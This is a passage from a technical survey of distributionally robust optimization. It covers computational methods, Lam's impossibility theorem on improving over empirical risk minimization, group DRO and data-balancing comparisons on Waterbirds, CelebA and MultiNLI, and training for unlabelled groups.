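ERM needs about 1/ε², or 10,000 in the example. The chi-square bound for adversarial sampling depends strongly on the radius. It is about the same as ERM's when the radius is of order 1/N, a choice meant for sampling error, but it grows with the size of the dataset when the radius is fixed to handle distribution shift.

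Measured gains are smaller than these bounds suggest. When training linear classifiers on digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Levy and colleagues' estimators needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradients than using all the data at every step. However, Levy and colleagues report that Curi and colleagues' sampler performs better in practice than its bound suggests.

### Training with Wasserstein sets

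For neural networks, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's method uses gradient ascent to increase ℓ(θ, z) − λ‖z − z_i‖² before each training step. The ascent is guaranteed to find the maximum if λ exceeds L/2, where L is a bound on how much the slope of the loss changes per unit of distance. In the earlier logistic regression with coefficients 3 and 4, L is 25/4 = 6.25, so λ must be above 3.125. Since the slope of that loss never exceeds 5, no input moves further than 5/6.25 = 0.8. For a network, the user also has to find a usable value of L.

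More ascent steps are needed as λ approaches its lower limit. With L = 1 and a well-chosen step size, ten steps leave at most 0.1% of the initial error when λ is 1, but up to 39% when λ is 0.55. Each step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ERM. In Wen and Yang's electricity test, Wasserstein DRO took 20 times as long as ERM.

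Sinkhorn DRO replaces the search with random sampling. It adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which spreads each example's probability over many nearby points instead of sending it to the single worst one. The inner maximum becomes a soft version of itself,

$$\lambda \delta\, \log\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim K_i}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\ell(\theta, z)}{\lambda \delta}\right)\right]$$

where K_i is a distribution of random perturbations around z_i and δ sets the amount of smoothing. The user draws perturbed copies and gives more weight to those with high losses, so there is no peak to search for.

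But the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so a bias returns. Suppose a perturbation produces a loss of 2.1 with probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 otherwise, and λδ is 1. The correct value is 0.59, but the estimate averages 0.30 with one draw and 0.38 with two. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) controls this bias with multilevel estimates and solves for the model at a fixed λ before adjusting λ.

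### Faster methods and software

Meng and colleagues' shrinkage-path heuristic avoids solving the DRO problem by searching for a good compromise on the straight line between two solutions that are usually easier to get: the ERM decision and the decision that minimizes the worst single outcome. For the newsvendor at the start of this section, recorded demands of 90, 100 and 110 give an ERM order of 100. The worst-outcome order is 120, where running out at a demand of 200 costs as much as selling nothing. Cross-validation then picks a point between the two, such as 105.

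The heuristic saves time mostly in tuning. Choosing among 30 radii with five-fold cross-validation requires solving the DRO problem 150 times, whereas the heuristic needs one worst-outcome solution and a few ERM solutions. It ran about 1,000 times faster than Wasserstein or Sinkhorn DRO in the newsvendor problem, and 1,000 to 10,000 times faster in a problem of scheduling medical appointments. It achieved 85–110% of Wasserstein DRO's median improvement over ERM in the newsvendor problem, but only 45–70% in the scheduling problem.

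The newsvendor figure probably overstates the method's benefit. Its test data mixed the training distribution with 20% uniform demand, and the best order for uniform demand is exactly the worst-outcome order at one end of the line. The scheduling test had no distribution shift. For a single fixed radius, Meng and colleagues expect only a modest saving, but they give a lower bound on the DRO optimum, so a user can check how much the heuristic loses without having to solve the full problem.

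When data arrive one at a time, the user can update the previous decision instead of starting again. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) recentre the ball after each observation, find a nearly worst-case distribution in it, take one gradient step and average the decisions so far. On a tiny problem with one decision and five possible demand values, this method processed 10,000 observations in 0.0225 seconds. Online ERM took 0.0037 seconds, and solving the problem from scratch at selected points took 0.5865 seconds. The guarantee holds for a fixed radius, but its error bound shrinks slowly in high dimensions.

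On daily bike rentals, the robust decision's mean profit was 2.4% lower than online ERM's, but its worst-case expected profit was 59% higher. Chen and colleagues computed that worst case over a ball of the same radius as in training, which allows a typical change of 1,000 rentals a day. The test therefore shows that the algorithm reached its objective, but not that such changes happen.

For convex problems, users can write the reformulation in a general modelling package such as CVXPY, which Meng and colleagues combined with commercial solvers. Levy and colleagues released open-source PyTorch code for their gradient estimators. Kuhn and colleagues point to a Python library by Vincent, Azizian, Malick and Iutzeler (2024) for smoothed Wasserstein methods.

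### Signs that the computation has failed

A falling training loss is weak evidence of progress, because the logged number is usually a batch estimate. In the earlier two-valued example, an update might lower the easy losses from 0.1 to 0 and raise the hard ones from 2.1 to 2.13. With batches of ten, the average estimate then falls from 1.40 to 1.39, while the true CVaR rises from 2.10 to 2.13. Periodically computing the losses on the whole dataset and recalculating the worst-case weights would reveal this. The check needs no gradients, so it takes much less computation than a training pass.

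| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable weights | A few examples hold nearly all the weight, different ones at each step; λ approaches zero or η swings widely | Larger batches, smaller steps for the dual variables, or a fixed penalty instead of a fixed radius |
| Inner problem not solved | More ascent steps or random starting points find a clearly higher loss | More steps, a larger λ, or Sinkhorn smoothing |
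| Batch loss falls but the worst-case loss does not | The two curves separate when the user evaluates the full dataset | Larger batches or multilevel estimates |

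## Testing whether robustness pays when the data do not shift

Solving a DRO problem correctly does not guarantee a better model than ERM. When training and test data come from the same distribution, DRO can only guard against sampling error, and ERM is very hard to improve on for smooth problems with plenty of data.

### Lam's impossibility theorem

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, which appeared in *Management Science* in 2025, compares methods by their excess loss over the best possible decision. The training sample is random, so each method's excess loss is random too, and Lam compares the whole distribution of it. He proves that as the sample grows, ERM is at least as good as DRO in second-order stochastic dominance. This means that

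$$\mathbb{E}[u(n \times \text{excess loss of ERM})] \le \mathbb{E}[u(n \times \text{excess loss of DRO})]$$

in the limit, for every non-decreasing convex function u. These functions cover anyone who prefers lower losses and dislikes extra variation around the same average. So we can't defend DRO by saying that it gives up a little on average to protect against an unlucky sample.

The theorem has five main conditions:

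- The observations are independent and come from the distribution in which the decision will be used.
- The number of parameters stays fixed as the sample grows.
- The expected loss is smooth and curves upwards around the best decision, and the solution responds smoothly to the data and the radius.
- The radius shrinks to zero, at any rate.
- A small radius shifts the solution in some definite direction, even with unlimited data.

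The result covers smooth f-divergence sets, ordinary penalties and, when the loss is convex in the data, Wasserstein balls of order one. It leaves out moment sets, whose solutions usually don't converge to the best decision.

### A bias and an extra spread

For large samples, the DRO solution is approximately

$$\hat\theta \approx \theta^* + \frac{Y}{\sqrt{n}} + \lambda K$$

where θ\* is the best decision, Y is normally distributed sampling error with mean zero, and K is the direction in which robustness shifts the solution. For Wasserstein sets λ is the radius, and for divergence sets it is the square root of the radius. With one parameter, and units chosen so that excess loss is the squared distance from θ\*,

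$$n \times \text{excess loss} \approx (Y + a)^2 = Y^2 + a^2 + 2aY, \qquad a = \sqrt{n}\,\lambda K$$

The first term is ERM's excess loss, and the second is a nonnegative bias. The third has mean zero conditional on Y², because Y and −Y are equally likely, so it adds spread without changing the mean. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the second and third terms vanish and DRO matches ERM. If λ shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√n, both terms remain and DRO is worse than ERM. If λ shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates.

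Suppose we want to estimate the mean of exponentially distributed waiting times, which average one hour, under squared error. We use a chi-square set with radius 2.71/n, calibrated to give a 95% upper bound on the lowest attainable loss. Long waits cause the largest losses, so DRO gives them more weight and overestimates the mean by about 1.16/√n hours on average. The excess loss multiplied by n averages 2.36 for DRO and 1 for ERM, with standard deviations of 2.72 and 1.41.

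Lam's theorem is consistent with the result that a well-chosen ridge penalty always reduces the mean squared error. That reduction is of order 1/n², while the excess loss is of order 1/n, so the reduction becomes a smaller fraction of the excess loss as n grows. Such a gain is called second-order. For example, for a variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, shrinking the sample mean by the best possible factor lowers the expected excess loss from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), which is 9% lower with ten observations and 0.1% lower with a thousand.

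### When a lasting gain is possible

Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, look for first-order gains, which remove a fixed share of the excess loss however large the sample. They write DRO, penalties and shrinkage as the ERM solution plus a correction, which is λ times a sample average. In the simplest case, the correction changes the expected excess loss by about

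$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\, b^2 + \frac{\rho_1 \lambda}{n} + \frac{\rho_2 \lambda^2}{2n}$$

where b is the bias of the correction, ρ₁ its covariance with ERM's own error, and ρ₂ its variance. If b is not zero, the best λ is of order 1/n and the gain is second-order. If b is zero and ρ₁ is not, the best λ is −ρ₁/ρ₂, which doesn't shrink with n, and it lowers the excess loss by ρ₁²/(2ρ₂n).

A first-order gain therefore requires the user to know something true about the distribution that makes the correction average zero at the best decision. Lam and Wang call this correct side information. The correction must also be correlated with ERM's error, which makes the information "geometrically effective". With b = 0, robustness no longer shifts the solution when data are unlimited. Lam's last condition excludes this case, so the two results are consistent.

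In regression, symmetric noise can serve as the side information. Chi-square DRO then gives equal weight to positive and negative errors of the same size, so even a fixed radius creates no bias. Without symmetry, a fixed radius can bias the estimate however much data there is. For the waiting times, a radius fixed at 0.1 leaves the estimate about 0.2 hours too high, an excess loss of about 0.04. ERM's expected excess loss is already lower than this with 26 observations.

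Lam and Wang report that the best chi-square method achieves a first-order gain for least squares when the noise has a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, but not when the noise is normal. For least absolute deviations, which minimizes the average absolute error, the reverse holds. However, they allow λ to be negative, which means optimizing against the *best* distribution in the set. For estimating a single centre by least squares, their formula for the covariance is proportional to

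$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^4] - 3\sigma^4$$

where ε is the noise and σ² its variance. This is zero for normal noise and 3σ⁴ for Laplace noise. A positive covariance means that a positive radius magnifies ERM's error, so the Laplace gain requires a negative λ. Worst-case DRO makes least squares worse there.

The table gives the large-sample change in expected excess loss when worst-case chi-square DRO with a fixed radius of 0.1 replaces ERM in this single-centre problem.

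| Noise | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −41% | −54% |
| Normal | +14% | −28% |
| Laplace | +143% | +10% |

DRO puts more weight on large errors. This helps with uniform noise, where the extreme observations locate the centre precisely, and hurts with Laplace noise, where they carry little information about it. Under absolute error, DRO moves the estimate from the sample median towards the sample mean. This improves the estimate when the noise is normal, but someone who knew the noise was normal could use the sample mean directly, which has 36% less excess loss than the median.

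### Lam and Wang's experiments

Their first experiment simulates least-squares linear regression with normal, Laplace and Student t noise. They tried values of λ from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.0025 and kept the one with the lowest expected excess loss. The chi-square method clearly beat ERM with Laplace and t noise but not with normal noise, and the best λ approached zero as the sample grew only with normal noise. This matches the theory. But Laplace and t noise have heavy tails, for which the single-centre formula gives a negative λ, so these gains are not evidence for worst-case DRO.

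The second experiment uses real sales data for a newsvendor who pays 1 per unit and sells at 5. The ordinary method weights past days by their similarity to the current day, using nearest neighbours, a decision tree or a random forest. Lam and Wang's method adds a correction based on a separate forecast of mean demand. The ranges below show the increase in profit over the ordinary method across the three weightings.

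| Dataset | Product–shop pairs | Observations per pair | Chi-square | Ordinary penalty | Lam and Wang's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 7 | 765 | 0.12–0.85% | 0.15–0.37% | 0.5–4.5% |
| Bakery | 105 | 1,215 | 0.06–0.40% | 0.06–0.21% | 1.6–7.7% |
| SID | 500 | 1,826 | 0.01–0.18% | under 0.04% | 0.7–0.8% |

The chi-square and penalty figures use the settings that turned out best in hindsight, and the gains are still below 1%. The correction's gain was statistically significant in eight of the nine cases, but its forecasts drew on information from other products or shops. On the restaurant data, Lam and Wang also gave the ordinary method the demand for other products as an extra input. With random forest weights, this raised profit by 1.8%, compared with 0.5% for their correction. The extra information may therefore matter more than how a method uses it.

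### What can still justify DRO

The theorem describes the limit of large samples, so it doesn't rule out gains with 20 or 200 observations. DRO sometimes raises average reward slightly, and Gotoh and colleagues prove that this gain disappears as the sample grows. Lam mentions inventory problems in which operational statistics, a method that isn't DRO, beats ERM at every sample size, but it requires knowing which family the demand distribution belongs to.

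*High dimension.* Lam keeps the number of parameters fixed, but many models have about as many parameters as observations. Suppose we estimate 100 means from 100 observations, each mean with a standard error of 0.1, and the squares of the true means add up to 1. Multiplying the estimates by the best shrinkage factor then halves the expected excess loss. For a single mean of 1 with the same standard error, the best factor would reduce the loss by only 1%. Wasserstein DRO can achieve gains like those in the first case when it is equivalent to a suitable penalty, but using that penalty directly can achieve them too.

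Lam's theorem ranks decisions only by expected loss, so it does not cover a user who also cares how much the loss varies from case to case. In the waiting-time example with 100 observations, DRO raises the expected loss by about 1% and lowers the variance of the loss in a single case by about 11%. Gotoh and colleagues recommend making this trade deliberately. Lam objects that the loss function should already include any dislike of risk, and that variation between cases averages out when someone uses a decision many times. His objection is strong for a classifier that handles a million cases but weak for a factory that a firm builds once.

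Gotoh and colleagues also cite their earlier result that some solution always has a lower expected loss than the sample-average solution if optimistic solutions are allowed as well as worst-case ones. But optimism makes the decision more sensitive to errors in the estimated distribution, and DRO is meant to reduce that sensitivity.

Some users need the worst-case loss as an upper bound on the true expected loss. Lam credits Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2020) with showing that a form of divergence DRO gives the tightest possible bound when the probability that the true loss exceeds the bound must fall exponentially, at a chosen rate, as the sample grows. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the quality of a decision, not the accuracy of its predicted loss. If data are plentiful, a user can instead keep the ERM decision and compute a bound from a held-out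 sample. With 1,000 held-out cases and a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95% upper bound is only 0.03 above the average held-out loss.

If the expected loss has a kink at the best decision, ERM's excess loss can fall as slowly as 1/√n, and chi-square DRO can do better, as in Duchi and Namkoong's median example. The expected loss can be smooth even when the loss function has a kink. This happens in the newsvendor problem when demand is continuous, and ERM already achieves the 1/n rate there.

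### A test to run

It helps to first estimate how much a robust method could gain. For a newsvendor with cost c, price p and demand density f at the best order, Lam and Wang give ERM's expected excess loss as c(p − c)/(2pfn). With a cost of 4, a price of 10, normal demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and 100 days of data, the excess loss is 0.62 per day, while the best order earns about 523. A method that removed all the sampling error would therefore raise profit by only 0.12%.

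If the possible gain is worth pursuing, a fair comparison goes as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%), and repeat this 50 times.
2. On each training part, fit plain ERM, ERM with an ordinary penalty, and DRO. Tune the penalty and the radius by the same cross-validation, with equally many candidate values. If DRO is equivalent to that penalty, there is nothing to compare.
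3. On each test part, record the average loss and the standard deviation of the individual losses.
4. Report how DRO differs from penalized ERM on both measures, and how much the differences vary between splits. The splits reuse the same data, so the usual standard error is too small. A common correction multiplies it by √(1 + 50/4), or about 3.7, for this design.
5. Repeat the comparison with a quarter of the training data. In large samples, a first-order gain in average loss should be about four times larger with the smaller sample, and a second-order gain about sixteen times larger. If the gain is second-order, collecting more data will soon make DRO unnecessary.
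6. If the purpose is an upper bound, also count how often the average test loss exceeds DRO's worst-case training loss. Small test parts will exceed it more often than the true expected loss does, because their averages are noisy.

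## Training for the worst group when groups are labelled

A model with high average accuracy can still fail on a small group of cases, and its average accuracy will fall if that group becomes more common after deployment. Group DRO guards against this kind of subpopulation shift by minimizing the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss over all examples. The user has to choose the groups in advance and label every training example with its group.

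### Groups and their worst mixture

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known test, Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is a *spurious attribute*, meaning that it usually matches the type of bird in the training data but doesn't determine it.

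Each combination of label and attribute forms a group. The table of group sizes in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) seems to have the birds and backgrounds swapped, so this report follows Sagawa and colleagues, who identify the smallest group as waterbirds on land.

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
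| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on every image in the two small groups.

Group DRO's ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g and q_g the group's share of the mixture. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, and it equals that member when all the weight is there, so

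$$\sup_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

The worst mixture is therefore the worst single group, and the user doesn't need to choose a radius. The set includes a population made up entirely of waterbirds on land, which account for 56 images, or 1.2% of the training data. A CVaR set wide enough to include that population would have to let any image's weight rise to 86 times its original value. It would therefore also include populations made up of any other 56 images, including mislabelled ones.

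### The algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train the group weights and the model together. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the loss L_g of each group on the current data.
2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, Σ q_g L_g.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5. The multipliers are exp(0.1) = 1.105 and exp(0.5) = 1.649, so the new weights are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses never changed, the weights would be 0.02 and 0.98 after ten rounds. Normally the extra weight lowers the harder group's loss, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

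An earlier algorithm trained only on the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their algorithm changes the group weights gradually, and they prove that its expected error with a convex loss falls in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. One pass through the training data takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

### The founding experiment

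Sagawa and colleagues also used two larger datasets. In CelebA, the blond-hair task from the DORO experiments, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are much more common in contradictions, and the smallest of the six groups is entailments with negation, with 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

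They started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | ERM | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| | Group DRO | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on the parameters | ERM | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| | Group DRO | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
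| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Under standard training, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA, almost nothing on MultiNLI, and 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless summarize these results as showing no improvement.

Early stopping, which ends training before the model fits all the data, exaggerates group DRO's advantage over ERM because ERM fits the large groups first. On Waterbirds, early-stopped ERM had only 7.1% accuracy on the worst group, even on the training data. ERM trained to convergence is a stronger baseline on Waterbirds and CelebA. Early-stopped group DRO improves worst-group accuracy over converged ERM by 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA, compared with 79 and 63 over early-stopped ERM. On MultiNLI, the gain is about 12 points over either baseline. Early-stopped group DRO's average accuracy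 is lower than converged ERM's by 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI.

### Why group DRO needs regularization

A large network can have more parameters than training examples and fit every example perfectly. A model with zero loss on every example has the lowest possible loss under any weighting of the groups, so it minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives. In the standard runs, ERM already classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples correctly. Its mistakes were on new examples, which neither objective includes.

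Many models fit the training data perfectly, so the weights could still influence which one training reaches. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that the weights don't affect which model is reached for linear models with squared error, as long as the inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and reweighting changes only the multiples.

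For example, suppose a model has three parameters that start at zero, and two training examples: input (1, 0, 1) with target 1, and input (0, 1, 1) with target −1. During training, the parameters always have the form a(1, 0, 1) + b(0, 1, 1), and only a = 1 and b = −1 fit both targets. Training therefore ends at (1, −1, 0) under any weighting that brings the loss to zero. The parameters (2, 0, −1) would also fit the targets, but training can't reach them.

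Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided the learning rate is small and the example weights settle at positive values. The difference between the reweighted model's predictions and ERM's shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. Regularization changes this only if it is strong enough to lower training performance significantly. The theorem describes a limit of infinite width and endless training, so it doesn't contradict the 17-point gain of an ordinary network on Waterbirds.

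Sagawa and colleagues set the strong penalties at 10,000 times the usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The models could then no longer fit all the training data, so the choice of objective mattered. On Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% with ERM and 97.5% with group DRO. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

### Adjusting for group size

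Small groups are easier to overfit. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an allowance to each group's training loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the user tunes. The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. The smallest group's training loss must then be 0.23 lower than the largest group's for the two to count equally. The same allowance would have no effect in ERM, because it would add a constant to the average.

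The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%. With C = 4, results on Waterbirds improved for the small groups but worsened for the large ones.

### Group DRO as ERM on other data

If the loss is convex, group DRO gives the same model as ERM on some reweighted dataset, under mild technical conditions. Suppose two groups have losses θ² and (θ − 1)² + 0.5. Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two, which gives θ = 0.75, where both equal 0.5625. ERM gives the same θ if the second group makes up three quarters of the data.

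Equal proportions would give θ = 0.5, with losses of 0.25 and 0.75. This θ also minimizes the worst-case excess loss, since 0.5 of the second group's loss is unavoidable. Balancing the groups therefore doesn't generally minimize the highest loss, and finding the proportions that do requires solving the DRO problem.

Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for non-convex losses, which neural networks have. With two data points, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but the minimizer of any weighted average has a worst-case loss of 1.0. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, also relate DRO to training on a weighted dataset, including for non-convex losses. The counterexample implies that their equivalence can't always extend to the model with the lowest weighted loss. They also warn against concluding that fighting bias is just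 a matter of finding one "unbiased" dataset. In the two-group example, the right proportions depend on the loss functions, so a dataset that suits one model may not suit another.

### The challenge from data balancing

The simplest alternatives to group DRO balance the groups in training. *Reweighting* samples from every group equally often. *Subsampling* randomly discards examples from the larger groups until all groups are the size of the smallest, then trains with ERM.

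Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularization of both group DRO and reweighting, and found that group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, 5.6 on CelebA and 12.9 on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider search, trying 50 random settings of the learning rate, batch size and regularization for each method. They ran each setting five times and chose among the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also added CivilComments, the collection of toxic and non-toxic comments used in the DORO experiments. The table gives worst-group test accuracy with standard deviations.

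| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% | 67.6 ± 1.2% | 61.3 ± 2.0% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% | 69.6 ± 1.0% | 72.0 ± 1.9% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 85.6 ± 2.3% | 68.9 ± 0.8% | 71.8 ± 1.4% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 78.0 ± 0.7% | 69.9 ± 1.2% | 80.5% |

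Group DRO has the highest average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and the three methods that train with group labels don't differ significantly.

ERM also did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' original experiment. In their tuned comparison, group DRO beat ERM by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. Here it wins by 2 and 7 points, probably because ERM benefited from the wider search. Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI barely changed, from 11 points to 10.

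On Waterbirds, subsampling keeps only 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images. An average epoch across the datasets took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues point out that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra data. The networks were also pretrained, so they did not have to learn what birds look like from 224 images alone.

The methods need group labels in the validation data and strong regularization. The table shows how many points the average worst-group accuracy drops without each.

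| Method | No group labels in validation | Weak regularization |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Reweighting groups | −17.2 | −12.0 |
| Subsampling groups | −10.4 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | −14.9 | −10.3 |

Group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. ERM with labels only in the validation data reaches 73.5%, while group DRO with labels only in the training data reaches 65.6%. A user who can label only a few examples should therefore label validation data first. In the second column, reweighting and group DRO depend heavily on regularization while subsampling hardly does, which agrees with the theory of Zhai and colleagues.

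Reweighting with early stopping comes close to subsampling. In one epoch of balanced sampling on Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times, while about 71% of the landbirds on land don't appear.

### Why discarding data can help

Discarding 95% of a dataset can lower a model's worst-group error, even though more data usually lowers error. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains why for linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly. In this setting, training with the logistic loss leads to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies midway between the closest points of the two classes.

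The points closest to the boundary are the extremes of each class, and the extremes of a larger sample tend to lie further from the mean. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed, with mean −4 in the majority class, mean 4 in the minority class, and standard deviation 1 in both. The highest of 3,498 majority examples lies about 3.4 above its class mean, at −0.6, and the lowest of 56 minority examples lies about 2.1 below its class mean, at 1.9. The boundary is halfway between them, at about 0.7, and the classifier misclassifies about 1 in 2,300 new minority examples. With samples of equal size, the boundary would be close to 0 and the rate about 1 in 32,000.

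Reweighting can't correct this because it leaves the extreme points where they are. Subsampling removes most of the majority's extreme points and restores the symmetry. *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a 2026 library for testing robustness, cites a matching experimental result by Sagawa and others (2020) that, in networks with more parameters than examples, subsampling the majority lowered the minority's error, while giving the minority more weight did not.

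Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a similar result for balanced classes that contain unequal groups, where the boundary tilts instead of shifting. The benefit of subsampling depends on the tails of the data. If the feature is uniformly distributed, both samples reach almost to the edge of the range, so the boundary stays near the middle and subsampling makes no difference.

### A reproducibility study with very small groups

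Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO with much less data. Most of their nine image tasks had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They first trained a network with ERM and then tried to repair it with each method. Averaged over the nine tasks, the test results with true group labels were:

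| Method | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than the balancing method, deep feature reweighting, on seven of the nine tasks, but this is not a fair test of either method. Deep feature reweighting works best with data that was not used to train the network, and Delzer and Bender reused training images that the network had usually fitted already. They started group DRO from a network whose training loss was often close to zero, where reweighting has little effect, so the results are weak evidence of how well group DRO works when training from scratch.

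Counterfactual knowledge distillation edits images until the network's prediction changes, then adds the misleading edited images to the training data with correct labels. A second network, trained on balanced data, supplied those labels in place of a human expert. The method therefore had information that the others lacked, and Bender is one of its inventors.

More generally, validation accuracy is unreliable when a group has few validation examples. If a minority group has only two validation images, a model that is right on 60% of the group has a 36% chance of classifying both correctly and appearing perfect. Delzer and Bender found that validation results overestimated test accuracy and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

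### When group DRO still has a case

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, because it is fast and needs little regularization. The best reason to try other methods as well is a dataset like MultiNLI. Subsampling discards about the same share of the data there as on Waterbirds, so the amount discarded can't by itself explain why the results differ. They suggest that the difference depends on how much of the data the spurious attribute affects. Every Waterbirds image has a background, but only 7% of MultiNLI sentence pairs contain one of the negation words. A classifier has to learn a good deal about the other 93%, and balancing the groups discards much of that data to remove a fairly mild bias. Group DRO can raise the weight of the worst groups without forcing all groups to have equal weight.

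Another reason is that some groups are harder than others, which matters if the user cares about the highest loss itself and not the excess loss. Equal weights then leave the hardest group with a higher loss than necessary, as in the two-group example.

In either case, the smallest group needs enough labelled validation examples. With 100 examples, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, which is larger than the difference between subsampling and group DRO on three of Idrissi and colleagues' four datasets.

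The measure that matters in the application is also worth checking, because it may not improve when group losses fall. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports results on a task where models assign codes and sub-codes to text. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the average group loss but also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 2.1 points for codes and 1.4 for sub-codes. A modified weighting rule raised both scores by 1.1 points.

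Group DRO also protects only against changes in how common the groups are. If waterbirds on land become more frequent and belong to different species, the new distribution lies outside the ambiguity set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of species within the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset. Most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy, and one that had scored slightly higher than the paper's method on the original test lost about 35%. The paper proposes an ambiguity set that also allows the distribution within each group to change.

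## Training for the worst group when groups are not labelled

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and such labels are often missing. A speech recognition service, for example, rarely asks users about their accents. Several methods are designed to protect the groups anyway, though most still use some group labels.

### A bound without labels

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that ERM can drive away a minority group when a service retrains on its own users' data. People who get poor results leave, so their group supplies less data, and the next model serves the group even worse.

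In one of their examples, every user in one group has the value −1 and every user in the other has the value 1. The model predicts a single number θ for everyone, and the loss is squared error. After each round, a fraction exp(−loss) of each group's users stays, and the same number of new users joins each group. When the groups are equal, ERM predicts 0 and both have a loss of 1, but this balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, θ moves towards its value, more of its users stay, and the gap between the two groups' shares grows by about 10% a round. θ approaches the larger group's value, and the smaller group's loss approaches 4. A model that minimized the worse-off group's loss would keep θ at 0 whatever the group sizes, and new arrivals would even out the numbers.

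To approximate this without knowing who is in which group, Hashimoto and colleagues minimize the worst-case loss over a chi-square ball. For a minority group that makes up a fraction α of the population P,

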